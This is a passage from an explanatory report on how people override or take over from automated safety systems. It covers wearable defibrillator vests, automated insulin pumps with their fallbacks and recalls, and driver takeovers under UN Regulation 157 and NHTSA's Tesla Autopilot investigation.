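Ringquist and colleagues supply the best evidence of the opposite failure. All 676 of their patients had VT for which the vest eventually delivered an appropriate shock, and 175 of them (26%) had pressed the button first. Pressing went with a longer time in VT:

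| Heart rate at onset | Patients who pressed | Median time in VT, no press | Median time in VT, with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 to 170 | 37 of 103 (36%) | 67 s | 117 s |
| Above 170 | 138 of 573 (24%) | 33 s | 83 s |

The typical delay was therefore about 50 seconds. For a quarter of those who pressed the button, VT lasted more than 208 seconds in the slower group and more than 140 seconds in the faster group.

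It is unclear whether the delay did any harm. The patients who pressed the button were conscious, so their hearts were still pumping well enough, and many may have been in less danger than those who fainted at once. The paper found no significant difference in survival or shock success between slow and fast VT, but it didn't compare these outcomes between patients who pressed and those who didn't. It also covers only people who eventually got a shock, so it leaves out anyone whose VT stopped without one after a press.

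Two papers report deaths in cases where the button had been used. Koepsel, Dreher and colleagues (2024), in *No beneficial use of the wearable cardioverter defibrillator*, describe a 42-year-old woman with muscular dystrophy who inhibited a shock during repeated bouts of VT that ended by themselves. She died shortly after being admitted to hospital because her heart could no longer pump enough blood. *Prevention of Early Sudden Cardiac Death after Myocardial Infarction* reports two patients who died in an electrical storm, a rapid series of dangerous rhythms. The vest had treated these rhythms except when the patient aborted the shock. Both patients were in intensive care and no longer wearing the vest when they died. Neither paper attributes a death to the button, and nothing in these accounts suggests that an earlier shock would have saved any of the three patients.

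### Why a withheld shock is not always an avoided error

Patients sometimes withhold shocks for rhythms the vest is built to treat, so the total number of withheld shocks overstates how many mistakes they corrected. Israel and colleagues come close to treating that total as corrected mistakes when they write that 4.5% of VEST's patients avoided an "unnecessary" shock by using the button. In WEARIT-II-Europe, patients withheld a shock in 47 episodes. Of these, 23 were fast rhythms in the upper chambers, for which a shock would have been a mistake, and 24 were real, sustained VT, which the vest is built to treat. The Swiss figures are more lopsided. Of the 111 confirmed episodes, 89 were sustained ones in which the patient withheld the shock, and only 17 ended in a shock.

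Pressing the buttons during real VT can still be right. Wäßnig and colleagues found 242 episodes, in 70 patients, in which a wearer pressed the buttons and the VT then ended by itself. Some lasted more than eight minutes without the wearer losing consciousness. These people avoided a painful shock they didn't need. But the researchers could call the shocks "safely withheld" only because they knew how the episodes ended. When pressing the buttons, a wearer can't know whether the VT will stop by itself or whether they will faint first.

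Not every button press during a false alarm prevented a shock. The 781 WEARIT-II-Europe patients had 46 episodes of fast rhythm in the upper chambers. Patients pressed the button in 23 and received a shock in two, so the other 21 ended without either. Some of the 23 would surely also have ended without a shock if the patient had waited. The button therefore corrected fewer than 23 errors in that registry, or less than half of the total, plus whatever share of the 24 VT episodes is counted as needless shocks.

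A better record would show, for each button press, whether the alarm was false, the abnormal rhythm stopped by itself, or a shock came later, and in that last case, the patient's condition by then. The vest's network already stores most of the data needed.

### A newer vest with fewer false alarms

Since July 2021, US doctors have also been able to prescribe ASSURE, a vest made by Kestra, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2021). Its override works on the same principle, in that a conscious patient can disarm the shock while an unconscious one receives it, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *DEVICE* entry.

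Kestra says on its product page, *Modern Wearable Cardiac Protection*, that 94% of ASSURE patients never have a false shock alarm, compared with 54% for the other vest. The 54% is believable because 53% of the Hamburg patients had no alarms at all and 42% of the Berlin patients had no false alarms. But Kestra's two figures come from different groups of patients, and Kestra includes a disclaimer about head-to-head comparison. Dang and colleagues also cite a study that found lower false alarm rates with ASSURE. If the gap is even half as large as Kestra claims, it matters more than any improvement to the button, because a wearer who gets no false alarms has nothing to cancel and one less reason to take the vest off.

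Much less is known about what ASSURE wearers do when an alarm sounds. The protocol for Kestra's first detection study, *ASSURE WCD Clinical Evaluation* (2018), describes a test of how well the vest detects rhythms in daily life. The 94% figure is the share of people who had no false alarms, so it doesn't show how many of the other 6% pressed the button in time.

The vests also differ in the heart rate at which they start to look for VT, which is 170 beats per minute for ASSURE and 150 for the LifeVest. Better sensors would not remove the need to choose a threshold. Ringquist and colleagues, two of whom work for ZOLL, argue for the lower setting. In their sample, 103 of the 676 patients had VT between 150 and 170, and 31 of those 103 lost consciousness. The paper has no data on how many false alarms the lower threshold causes, so it can't show whether the benefit outweighs them. Still, the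 31 faints point to a real drawback of the higher threshold, because somebody who passes out at 160 beats per minute in a vest set to 170 gets neither an alarm nor a shock unless her heart speeds up.

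## Insulin pumps and the return to manual control

When an automated insulin pump leaves automatic mode, the wearer has to manage the dose again, and she may be asleep when that happens. This is more demanding than wearing a defibrillator vest, where she only has to press a button while she is awake.

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must supply it day and night. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can bring on confusion, seizures and unconsciousness, while too little lets glucose climb and can lead within hours to diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill. A pump delivers a slow background flow called basal insulin, and larger doses called boluses for meals or high readings. Automated insulin delivery adds a glucose sensor on the skin and an algorithm, on the pump or a phone, that changes the dose every few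 minutes. Most of these systems are "hybrid", meaning the wearer still has to request insulin for meals.

### Fixed rules and adaptive ones

Control-IQ, from the US company Tandem, largely follows fixed rules. According to training slides from the hospital group Advocate Health (2026), it starts from basal rates that the wearer or her clinic has programmed and adjusts them every five minutes, using a forecast of her glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the forecast is above 180 mg/dL, it adds a correction dose, at most once an hour. The current version, Control-IQ+, assumes that insulin stays active for five hours, and the wearer can't change that figure.

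Some insulin pumps learn from use, though modestly compared with the training of a phone agent. Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump (a "Pod") that sticks to the skin, tracks how much insulin the wearer needs per day and updates that total at each Pod change, according to a UK guide from Omnipod. According to MiniMed's *SmartGuard™ technology* page, the MiniMed 780G adjusts basal insulin every five minutes towards a target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL and can add corrections just as often. It also keeps a history of its own deliveries to fall back on.

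### What happens when automatic mode stops

The algorithm depends on the sensor, so a lost signal is the most obvious reason for it to stop. Omnipod 5's algorithm also stops if the pump has delivered the maximum dose, or none at all, for too long. Glucose that stays high despite maximum insulin suggests that the sensor is wrong or the insulin isn't reaching the body, and in either case continuing at the maximum dose would be a poor response.

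| System and trigger | What the pump then delivers | How automatic control returns |
|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ: no sensor data for 20 minutes | The programmed basal rates | Sensor data return |
| Omnipod 5: no sensor data for 20 minutes | A steady rate based on recent delivery; an alarm follows after an hour | Sensor data return |
| Omnipod 5: maximum or no insulin for too long | The same steady rate until the wearer clears the alarm, then the manual programme | She checks her glucose with a meter, waits at least five minutes and switches back |
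| MiniMed 780G: no usable sensor readings | Basal insulin based on past delivery, for up to four hours; then automatic mode ends | She does what the home screen requests, such as entering a meter reading |

The Omnipod's steady rate never exceeds the wearer's own manual programme, according to a user guide passage posted in the forum thread *Omnipod 5 alarm*. The four-hour limit comes from MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature* page. According to that page, automatic mode also ends if the wearer turns the feature off, suspends all insulin by hand for four hours, switches off the sensor or disconnects its transmitter.

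These fallbacks work well for a short gap. The pump keeps working much as pumps did before automation, and a sleeping wearer doesn't have to do anything right away. But she loses the algorithm that would cut the dose if her glucose fell.

A longer gap can expose outdated manual settings. On the 780G, these settings have no effect in automatic mode, so nobody would notice if they had become wrong. Insulin needs can change quickly. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, a study of Omnipod 5, the median daily dose of children aged 6 to 11 rose 17%, from 10.8 units in the first month to 12.6 in the third. Newly diagnosed children are an extreme case, but any family that has relied on automatic mode for a year could return to manual control with year-old rates. Control-IQ is probably less prone to this because its algorithm keeps using the programmed rates.

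The wearer can also override the system by leaving automatic mode, giving a bolus, restarting insulin that the pump has suspended, or rejecting the dose that the bolus calculator suggests. The newly diagnosed children and their families rejected a median of 2 to 4% of the calculator's suggestions, depending on age. At 4.7 boluses a day, that is roughly one rejection a week. Stopping insulin by hand can take several steps. On the device examined in *A heuristics matrix for evaluating the learnability of safety critical medical systems*, the user has to unlock the screen, open a menu, find "Suspend Delivery" near the bottom and confirm. The user cannot suspend delivery while a bolus is active.

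Returning to automatic control can also go wrong. Version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software could misread the glucose trend around a gap in sensor data if the reading at either end was above 255 mg/dL, and so deliver too much or too little insulin, according to the recall site ItsRecalled. The FDA's database lists what appears to be the same recall, covering 85 units, with instructions for wearers to turn Control-IQ+ off at once and run the pump on their programmed settings. Manual mode relies on those settings, so wearers have good reason to keep them up to date.

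### Who wakes up when the alarm sounds

People have far more time to respond to low glucose at night than to a robot about to tip off a kerb. Seizures may follow when glucose has been low for two to four hours, according to the review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*. But people often sleep through much of that time. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* cites a 2010 study in which glucose was low on 8.5% of nights, for 81 minutes on average. It also reports that almost half of such episodes went unnoticed by both patients and their families.

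Low blood glucose does not reliably wake people with type 1 diabetes. Schultes, Jauch-Chara and colleagues (2007), in *Defective Awakening Response to Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Patients with Type 1 Diabetes*, used an insulin infusion to lower sleeping volunteers' glucose to 2.2 mmol/L (about 40 mg/dL) over an hour. Ten of 16 healthy people woke, but only one of 16 with type 1 diabetes did. A device that needs a human response at night therefore has to wake someone first.

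The classic test of whether an alarm can do this is *Response to nocturnal alarms using a real-time glucose sensor* (2005). Buckingham, Block and colleagues used an infrared camera to film 20 children and teenagers overnight in a research centre. Each wore two GlucoWatches, which were early wrist-worn glucose sensors. The devices gave 240 alarms, three-quarters of them during sleep.

| | Share of alarms |
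|---|---|
| Woke the wearer, all ages | 29% |
| Children aged 4 to 6 responded | 17% |
| Children aged 7 to 11 responded | 20% |
| Adolescents responded | 53% |
| Parents responded | 37% |

Repeating an alarm made the wearer more likely to wake. Buckingham and colleagues grouped alarms less than half an hour apart into "events", and the wearer woke during 66% of them. If each alarm independently had a 29% chance of waking somebody, three in a row would do so 64% of the time. The real alarms weren't independent, since the first of the night woke 40% of wearers and later ones only 28%, perhaps because 55% of the events were false alarms.

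The child woke in all 11 events with confirmed low glucose, but 11 successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly one in four. The children were also in an unfamiliar place, where staff taking glucose measurements may have helped them wake.

Alarms work much better when they go to somebody who is awake. DeSalvo, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2014), in *Remote Glucose Monitoring in Camp Setting Reduces the Risk of Prolonged Nocturnal Hypoglycemia*, studied campers aged 7 to 21 at three diabetes camps. People responded to 54% of alarms on nights when campers wore their sensors as usual, and to all of them on nights when the readings also went to a remote monitor. The median episode of low glucose shortened only from 35 to 30 minutes, a difference that chance could explain. The benefit came from preventing the longest delays in response. With remote monitoring, no episode below 70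 mg/dL lasted more than two hours, and none below 50 mg/dL lasted more than 30 minutes.

At home, an alarm may wake the wearer's partner but not the wearer, according to *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes*, a review of the technology and its psychology. Parents often do the overnight monitoring for children. In research cited by *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, about 70% of parents and other caregivers of children who wear glucose sensors rated their own sleep as fairly bad or very bad.

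### Stopping insulin without waking anyone

Medtronic's Paradigm Veo insulin pump, released in 2009, could act on low glucose without a person. It sounded an alarm when the sensor reading fell below a set threshold. If the wearer didn't acknowledge the alarm, the pump suspended insulin for up to two hours and then restarted it. A watch that calls an ambulance also acts when its wearer doesn't respond, but a mistake by the pump is much less serious because it pauses insulin briefly and doesn't send out rescuers.

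Agrawal, Welsh and colleagues (2011), in *Usage and Effectiveness of the Low Glucose Suspend Feature*, analysed 27,216 of these suspensions in 935 patients. Of these, 45% lasted under five minutes, which suggests that somebody responded quickly. About 3,000 (11%) ran for essentially the full two hours, though some of those wearers may have been awake and content to leave the pump off. During these long suspensions, the average sensor reading rose from 59 to 102 mg/dL, and four hours after the start it was 150. That is a little high but not dangerous, so the feature could tolerate a fair number of false alarms.

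A randomised trial supports letting pumps suspend insulin. In *Threshold-based insulin-pump interruption for reduction of hypoglycemia*, people whose pumps could do this had 1.5 night-time lows a week, compared with 2.2 in the control group. A measure combining the depth and duration of those lows was 37.5% smaller. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2013) reported four severe episodes in the control group and none with suspension. If suspension made no difference and the groups were equal in size, all four would fall in the control group one time in 16, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. Medtronic funded the trial, which lasted three months and enrolled only people prone to lows.

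Later pumps suspend insulin before glucose gets low. *Characteristics of Automated Insulin Suspension and Glucose Responses with the Predictive Low-Glucose Management System* (Abraham, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examined 20,183 predictive suspensions in children and adolescents, more than two a day for each user. In 79% of them, glucose never fell below 3.5 mmol/L (63 mg/dL). Users restarted the insulin themselves in 34% of daytime suspensions but only 12% at night, and suspensions lasted the full two hours more often at night (18% against 5%). Most night-time suspensions therefore ended without anyone needing to wake and restart the insulin.

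The pump still needs a person to act in some cases. It can't take back insulin it has already delivered, so after a bolus that was much too large the wearer has to eat. Without readings from the sensor, it also can't detect low glucose and suspend insulin. People can also interfere with the automatic suspension. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* describes wearers who respond to a predictive alarm by eating carbohydrate although the pump has already stopped the insulin, and whose glucose then goes too high. Abraham and colleagues suspect the same cause for the higher daytime readings in their data.

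Families don't necessarily sleep better when they no longer need to wake. *Fear of hypoglycemia and sleep in children with type 1 diabetes* compared a pump using SmartGuard with a pump and a separate sensor that the user scans. Children woke about as often at night with either system (25.2 and 24.7 awakenings), and so did parents (16.1 and 16.3). In interviews for *Adolescents’ and their parents’ experiences of using a closed-loop system*, though, most families said they worried little about lows at night. Both findings can be true, since families may feel safer without waking less. One 14-year-old said she had slept through the first alarm a few times and woken when it got louder.

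### How much of the day the automation runs

Early hybrid systems interrupted sleep more than the pumps they replaced. *Frequency and Causes of Nocturnal Alarms in Youth and Young Adults* (2023) followed 76 people aged 7 to 24 who were starting on a first-generation system. They had 3.3 alarms a night with automatic mode off and 5.4 in the first two weeks with it on. The alarms were split evenly among four types: sensor maintenance, glucose thresholds, the pump, and the automation itself. Only about a quarter were therefore for glucose crossing a limit, and most of the rest served to keep the equipment running. Alarms became less frequent over the following year, but people also used the sensors and automatic mode less, which may explain some of the decline.

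Newer systems seem to keep users in automatic mode for longer. In *Transitioning to Omnipod 5®*, a 2026 study, adults spent an average of 90.9% of the time in automatic mode. Of the 94 who enrolled, 88 completed the 180 days, and the six who left may not have abandoned the pump. The newly diagnosed children, also on Omnipod 5, spent a median of 97% of the time in automatic mode over three months. These figures are encouraging, but neither study lasted the full year over which use of the early system declined.

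A high average can also include long gaps. At 90.9%, an adult spends about 2 hours and 10 minutes a day outside automatic mode, which could mean a few short exits each day or roughly one eight-hour night in four. Omnipod calls its fallback state "Automated Mode: Limited", so a study that counted it as automatic mode would overstate how long the sensor guided the dose. The gaps can matter. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a different system with 26 adults on dialysis, in which the only episode of severe low blood sugar in the closed-loop period occurred while the algorithm wasn't running.

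### A phone app that drained the pump

All the fallbacks described so far require the pump to have power. In February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of t:connect, an iPhone app that displays data from its t:slim X2 pump and can control some of the pump's functions. The app could crash repeatedly, and the phone's operating system would relaunch it each time. Each cycle caused extra Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery. A pump that shuts down stops delivering both the algorithm's insulin doses and the programmed ones.

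FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* put the recall in the most serious class. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the US, with 224 reported injuries and no deaths by 15 April. Tandem had told customers in March to update to version 2.7.1, but some pumps kept losing charge. In August Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) counted 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalisations. This is lower than the FDA's earlier number, probably because Tandem counted only confirmed high glucose or events that needed medical intervention. Version 2.8.2 corrected the problem on 20 August, more than six months after the faulty release.

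Until then the remedy depended on the wearer. Tandem advised charging the pump for 10 to 15 minutes every day, making sure it was nearly full before bed, and carrying backup supplies. The pump gave a low-battery alert, but the evidence from sleeping children suggests that an alert offers little protection during sleep. The advice to charge before bed was better because wearers could follow it while awake.

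A phone can also silence a warning without changing anything on the pump. In February 2025 the FDA warned that focus modes, app permissions, battery-saving settings and software updates could interfere with alerts from diabetes devices, according to Children's Health's *CGM alarms* page.

### Safety checks that stop the insulin

In several later recalls, the pump's own fault detection cut off the insulin. Faulty wiring in the speaker that sounds the alarm on some t:slim X2 pumps could trigger an error that stopped delivery. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) lists 700 adverse events and 59 injuries for that fault. The Tandem Mobi could wrongly detect a motor problem and stop, and MedTech Dive reported four serious injuries by November 2025.

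False alarms about blocked tubing caused the most injuries. Some Mobi pumps wrongly detected a blockage and suspended insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) report on the recall. Tandem asked customers to stop using the affected pumps and sent new instructions to all other Mobi users.

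The Veo also stopped insulin on readings that were sometimes wrong, yet Agrawal and colleagues found no dangerously high glucose after its two-hour suspensions. The important difference is that the Veo restarted by itself, whereas a Mobi with a false blockage alarm stayed off for as long as its wearer slept. Mobi users can also silence an alert or alarm for up to 30 minutes, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *How to Beat Alarm Burnout*.

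A pump that retried delivery after a few minutes might clear many false blockages without waking anyone. Tandem would have to show that retrying was safe when the blockage was real, because insulin built up behind it could then enter the body all at once.

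## Drivers taking over from assisted and automated driving

A driver may have only a few seconds to take over from a car that steers itself, whereas someone wearing an insulin pump usually has hours to respond when it leaves automatic mode. Many of these cars give no warning when the driver needs to take over.

Engineers sort driving automation into numbered levels. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged", according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are Level 2 systems. A Level 3 system lets the driver take her hands off the wheel and watch a film, and issues a takeover request when it reaches its limits.

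The driver's time budget for taking over therefore normally starts with an alarm at Level 3, but at Level 2 it starts when a hazard comes into view. The Level 2 driver has to notice both the hazard and the car's failure to react to it. This becomes harder as the system improves and drivers grow complacent, a risk that the United Nations rules for driver assistance, published on the EU's legal portal EUR-Lex, also recognise.

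### The sequence under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorway-type roads. It first limited the function to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safer stopping place. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car goes through these steps:

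| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keeps driving, shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and closes films and games on its own screens |
| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning and adds a signal that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre": switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
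| Until it stops | Keeps warning, and still lets the driver take over |
| After it stops | Stays put with its hazard lights on; the driver can't use the system again until she restarts the car |

At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. If the driver ignores the request, the car therefore needs at least 19 seconds and some 520 metres to stop, unless it slows down earlier. For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before it gets there.

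For an unexpected event, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may be much less than 520 metres away. Without relying on the driver, the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any operating speed, and must brake hard or swerve if a collision is imminent. So in normal operation, if the driver misses the request, the result is mostly an unwanted stop. After a severe failure, however, the car may start the manoeuvre at once and may no longer meet all the requirements.

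Stopping also has risks. The car has to choose the safest place it can reach, but if it can't change lanes, it stops in its own lane with traffic approaching from behind.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. It must issue a takeover request if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. It must also treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, in the past 30 seconds. It then warns her and issues a takeover request within 15 seconds. If a driver falls asleep just after her last recorded movement, nearly a minute may pass before the car begins to stop. This delay is tolerable only because the car is driving itself. With a Level 2 system on a motorway, the same delay would mean travelling about 1.6 kilometres with nobody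 watching the road.

If the driver brakes during automated driving without holding the wheel, the car slows down and issues a takeover request but keeps steering. Taking hold of the wheel in response to a request gives her control only once the car has confirmed that she is attentive, for example that she is looking at the road or the mirrors. The software may also overrule the driver by weakening or blocking an input that would cause an imminent collision, which protects a driver who wakes up and jerks the wheel.

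Governments are still revising the regulation. One proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt systems already approved under a newer UN regulation on automated driving. Another, which the UK and Germany made in September, would change the rules on safety management. Neither concerns the timings above.

### How long drivers take after a request

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the first clear control movement, such as turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%. The largest collection of results is a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that the mean takeover times in the meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

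Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) reused the data in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* and found that only one of the 520 means was longer than 8.7 seconds, so a single outlier makes that range look wider than it is. But each mean is an average over the people in one experimental condition, so the data don't show how long the slowest drivers took. Eriksson and Stanton looked at individual drivers who took over when nothing was urgent. Their times ran from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with some drivers taking much longer than most, according to Wang and Zhou (2026) in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*.

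Drivers have responded faster in real cars. In 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, each manufacturer's mean response time was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These were probably trained test drivers who were already watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would respond.

Liang and colleagues list results from many experiments, and a few of them show how much the circumstances matter:

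| What differed | Faster condition | Slower condition |
|---|---|---|
| Warning while watching a video | Visual and vibration: 1.88 s | Visual only: 2.42 s |
| Traffic, with no other task | Light: 2.58 s | Heavy: 3.52 s |
| Other task, in light traffic | None: 2.58 s | Phone conversation: 2.76 s |
| Age, while reading | Younger: 3.61 s | Older: 4.33 s |
| Time budget | 3 seconds: 2.07 s | 11 seconds: 3.47 s |

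Drivers take over faster when they have less warning. Ayoub and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which each extra second of warning added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time, although the effect may disappear when the warning is very short. Visual tasks slow drivers down, while listening makes little difference. A handheld device slows them more than a mounted one because they have to put it down first. Regulation 157 requires the car to close a film on its own screen when it asks the driver to take over, but this doesn't work for a film on a phone in the driver's hand.

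Warnings that combine two senses work better than a visual signal alone. In the video experiment, drivers responded about half a second faster with them, but the standard deviation within each condition was around one second. A better alarm therefore helps the average driver a little, but most of the variation between drivers remains. The evidence on age is mixed, as the experiment that varied traffic found no significant difference between younger and older drivers.

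### How much time to allow

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how long a car should give its driver. Researchers have often used 7 seconds, but some found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation with that budget. The budgets recommended in different experiments ran from 5 to 15 seconds. The review argues that no fixed figure suits every driver and road, and proposes that the car work out a new one each time:

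time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first deliberate input, when she still has to brake or change lanes. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the recommended budgets and got an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On these figures, a driver needs 8.65 seconds in total, with more than twice as long to deal with the situation as to start responding.

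The 6-second average is uncertain because it partly reflects which time budgets researchers chose to test. In eight of the 11 experiments in the review's table of budgets, researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested. A team that compares 4 seconds with 7 and prefers 7 has not shown that 7 is enough.

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 people each took over nine times in a simulator, at 100 km/h with a collision ahead. Safety and comfort were best when drivers had about 5 to 6 seconds left after reacting. But every driver had the same 7-second budget, so only those who reacted within 1 or 2 seconds had that much time left. The result may show that quick drivers do well, rather than that slow drivers would do well with more time. The clearer finding is that, with the same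 7 seconds, drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe as traffic got denser.

A time budget can also be too long. Drivers may mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm because they see nothing wrong, or they may return to what they were doing. Liang and colleagues draw the relationship as an upside-down U, with outcomes improving as the budget grows past the predicted takeover time, then slowly getting worse. The improvement is well supported, but there is less evidence for the decline, which mostly concerns comfort and efficiency because the review expects safety to stay high. In one study it cites, older drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

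An adaptive budget also depends on predicting takeover time well. Ayoub and colleagues describe an earlier model, built on 753 simulator takeovers, with a typical error of 0.81 seconds, which the buffer could cover. Their own model predicts the average takeover time for a given set of conditions, which is easier than predicting whether a particular driver will be slow. The car can extend the budget only if it detects the problem early enough.

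Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to take over, the shortest time after which Regulation 157 normally lets a car start to stop itself. That is longer than the 8.65 seconds above, but Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took much longer. With a 10-second limit, her car could have gone from 130 km/h to a stop and been stationary for six seconds before she first touched the controls. Because the car can stop itself, its maker can choose a time limit that suits most drivers without leaving the slowest ones to crash.

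### Why a fast first input is not a safe takeover

Takeover time covers only the start of the driver's response to the danger. Some studies in the 2026 review found that people get ready to use the controls in about the same time whatever the situation, probably because that part of the response is close to a reflex. Drivers also take over quickly but drive poorly when the time budget is very short, so a maker that judged its designs by takeover time alone would favour late warnings.

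Wang and Zhou show what happens on real roads after the first input. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip runs from 10 seconds before the driver assistance disengaged to 10 seconds after. About two-thirds show the cars' factory systems, and the rest show openpilot, an add-on system whose software also made the recordings. The researchers removed turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases, which left 6,206 takeovers.

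When drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The danger continued after disengagement. Wang and Zhou measured it by time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Of the 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement, 78.5% had a lower minimum time-to-collision in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

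The arithmetic of braking explains part of this. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, time-to-collision changes at the rate

−1 + s × b / c²

so it starts to rise only once b is greater than c²/s. In an invented example, a car is 40 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time-to-collision of 4 seconds. The driver brakes so that the closing speed falls by 2 metres per second every second. This is enough, because the two cars end up at the same speed with 15 metres between them. But c²/s is 2.5 at the start, so time-to-collision goes on falling for another 1.1 seconds, to about 3.9, before it recovers.

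Many of the 78.5% may have been adequate takeovers of this kind. The figure shows that the danger usually peaks after the driver has taken over, not that most takeovers go badly. The data also can't show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. Some cases were clearly serious, though. Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 takeovers they had selected as safety-critical, and 323 of them involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those 323, time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds after the driver took over.

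Emergency braking should therefore stay ready while the driver is taking over. Regulation 157 already requires the emergency functions to stay on when the automated system is switched off.

The recordings also suggest why drivers take over without being asked. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of braking to what drivers did after taking over, then ran it on the seconds before the takeover. The model responds to looming, which is closing speed divided by distance. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was approaching the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted a human driver would. For each extra 0.01 per second of looming above the model's prediction, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. Accounting for this extra looming improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, but the association is consistent with drivers stepping in when they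 see the car braking later than they would, a cue they miss while looking at a phone.

ADAS-TO contains only drivers who did take over, so it can't show how often drivers fail to.

### Crashes in which the driver did not act

The best record of drivers who failed to take over comes from the US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. For NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the regulator reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

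| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 (17%) |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 (37%) |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 (39%) |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 (7%) |

In a separate count of 135 incidents, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82%, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. In more than half of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds, about twice the average takeover time in experiments. Most of these drivers had enough time to act but apparently didn't notice that they needed to. An alarm when the hazard came into view would probably have prevented many of these crashes or made them less severe.

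Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall* reported NHTSA's interim findings on Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes. Where there was video, the scene had been visible for an average of 8 seconds, while Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average. Hardly any driver could take over in that time, so such a late handover can't count as a takeover request. In an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, which NHTSA investigated in 2016, a lorry's trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

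These figures have the opposite bias to ADAS-TO because the regulator started from crashes, which leaves out drivers who saw the stopped lorry and braked in time. Neither source gives the most important number, the share of all Autopilot failures in which the driver acted in time. Tesla couldn't supply a reliable crash rate either. NHTSA found that the company mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US.

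An override can also lead to a crash. In another group of 111 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, without meaning to or without realising it, while the automatic speed control stayed on. The car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 ended in a crash less than five seconds after the override. Regulation 157 forbids this kind of partial switch-off in Level 3 cars, so when the driver turns the system off, the car may not switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling its speed.

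NHTSA also faulted Autopilot for resisting drivers' small steering corrections and switching off its steering if they persisted. The other makers' systems NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it afterwards. A driver who has to restart the system after each small correction learns to leave the wheel alone, and gets less of the hands-on practice that would help in an emergency.

### How a car checks that the driver is paying attention

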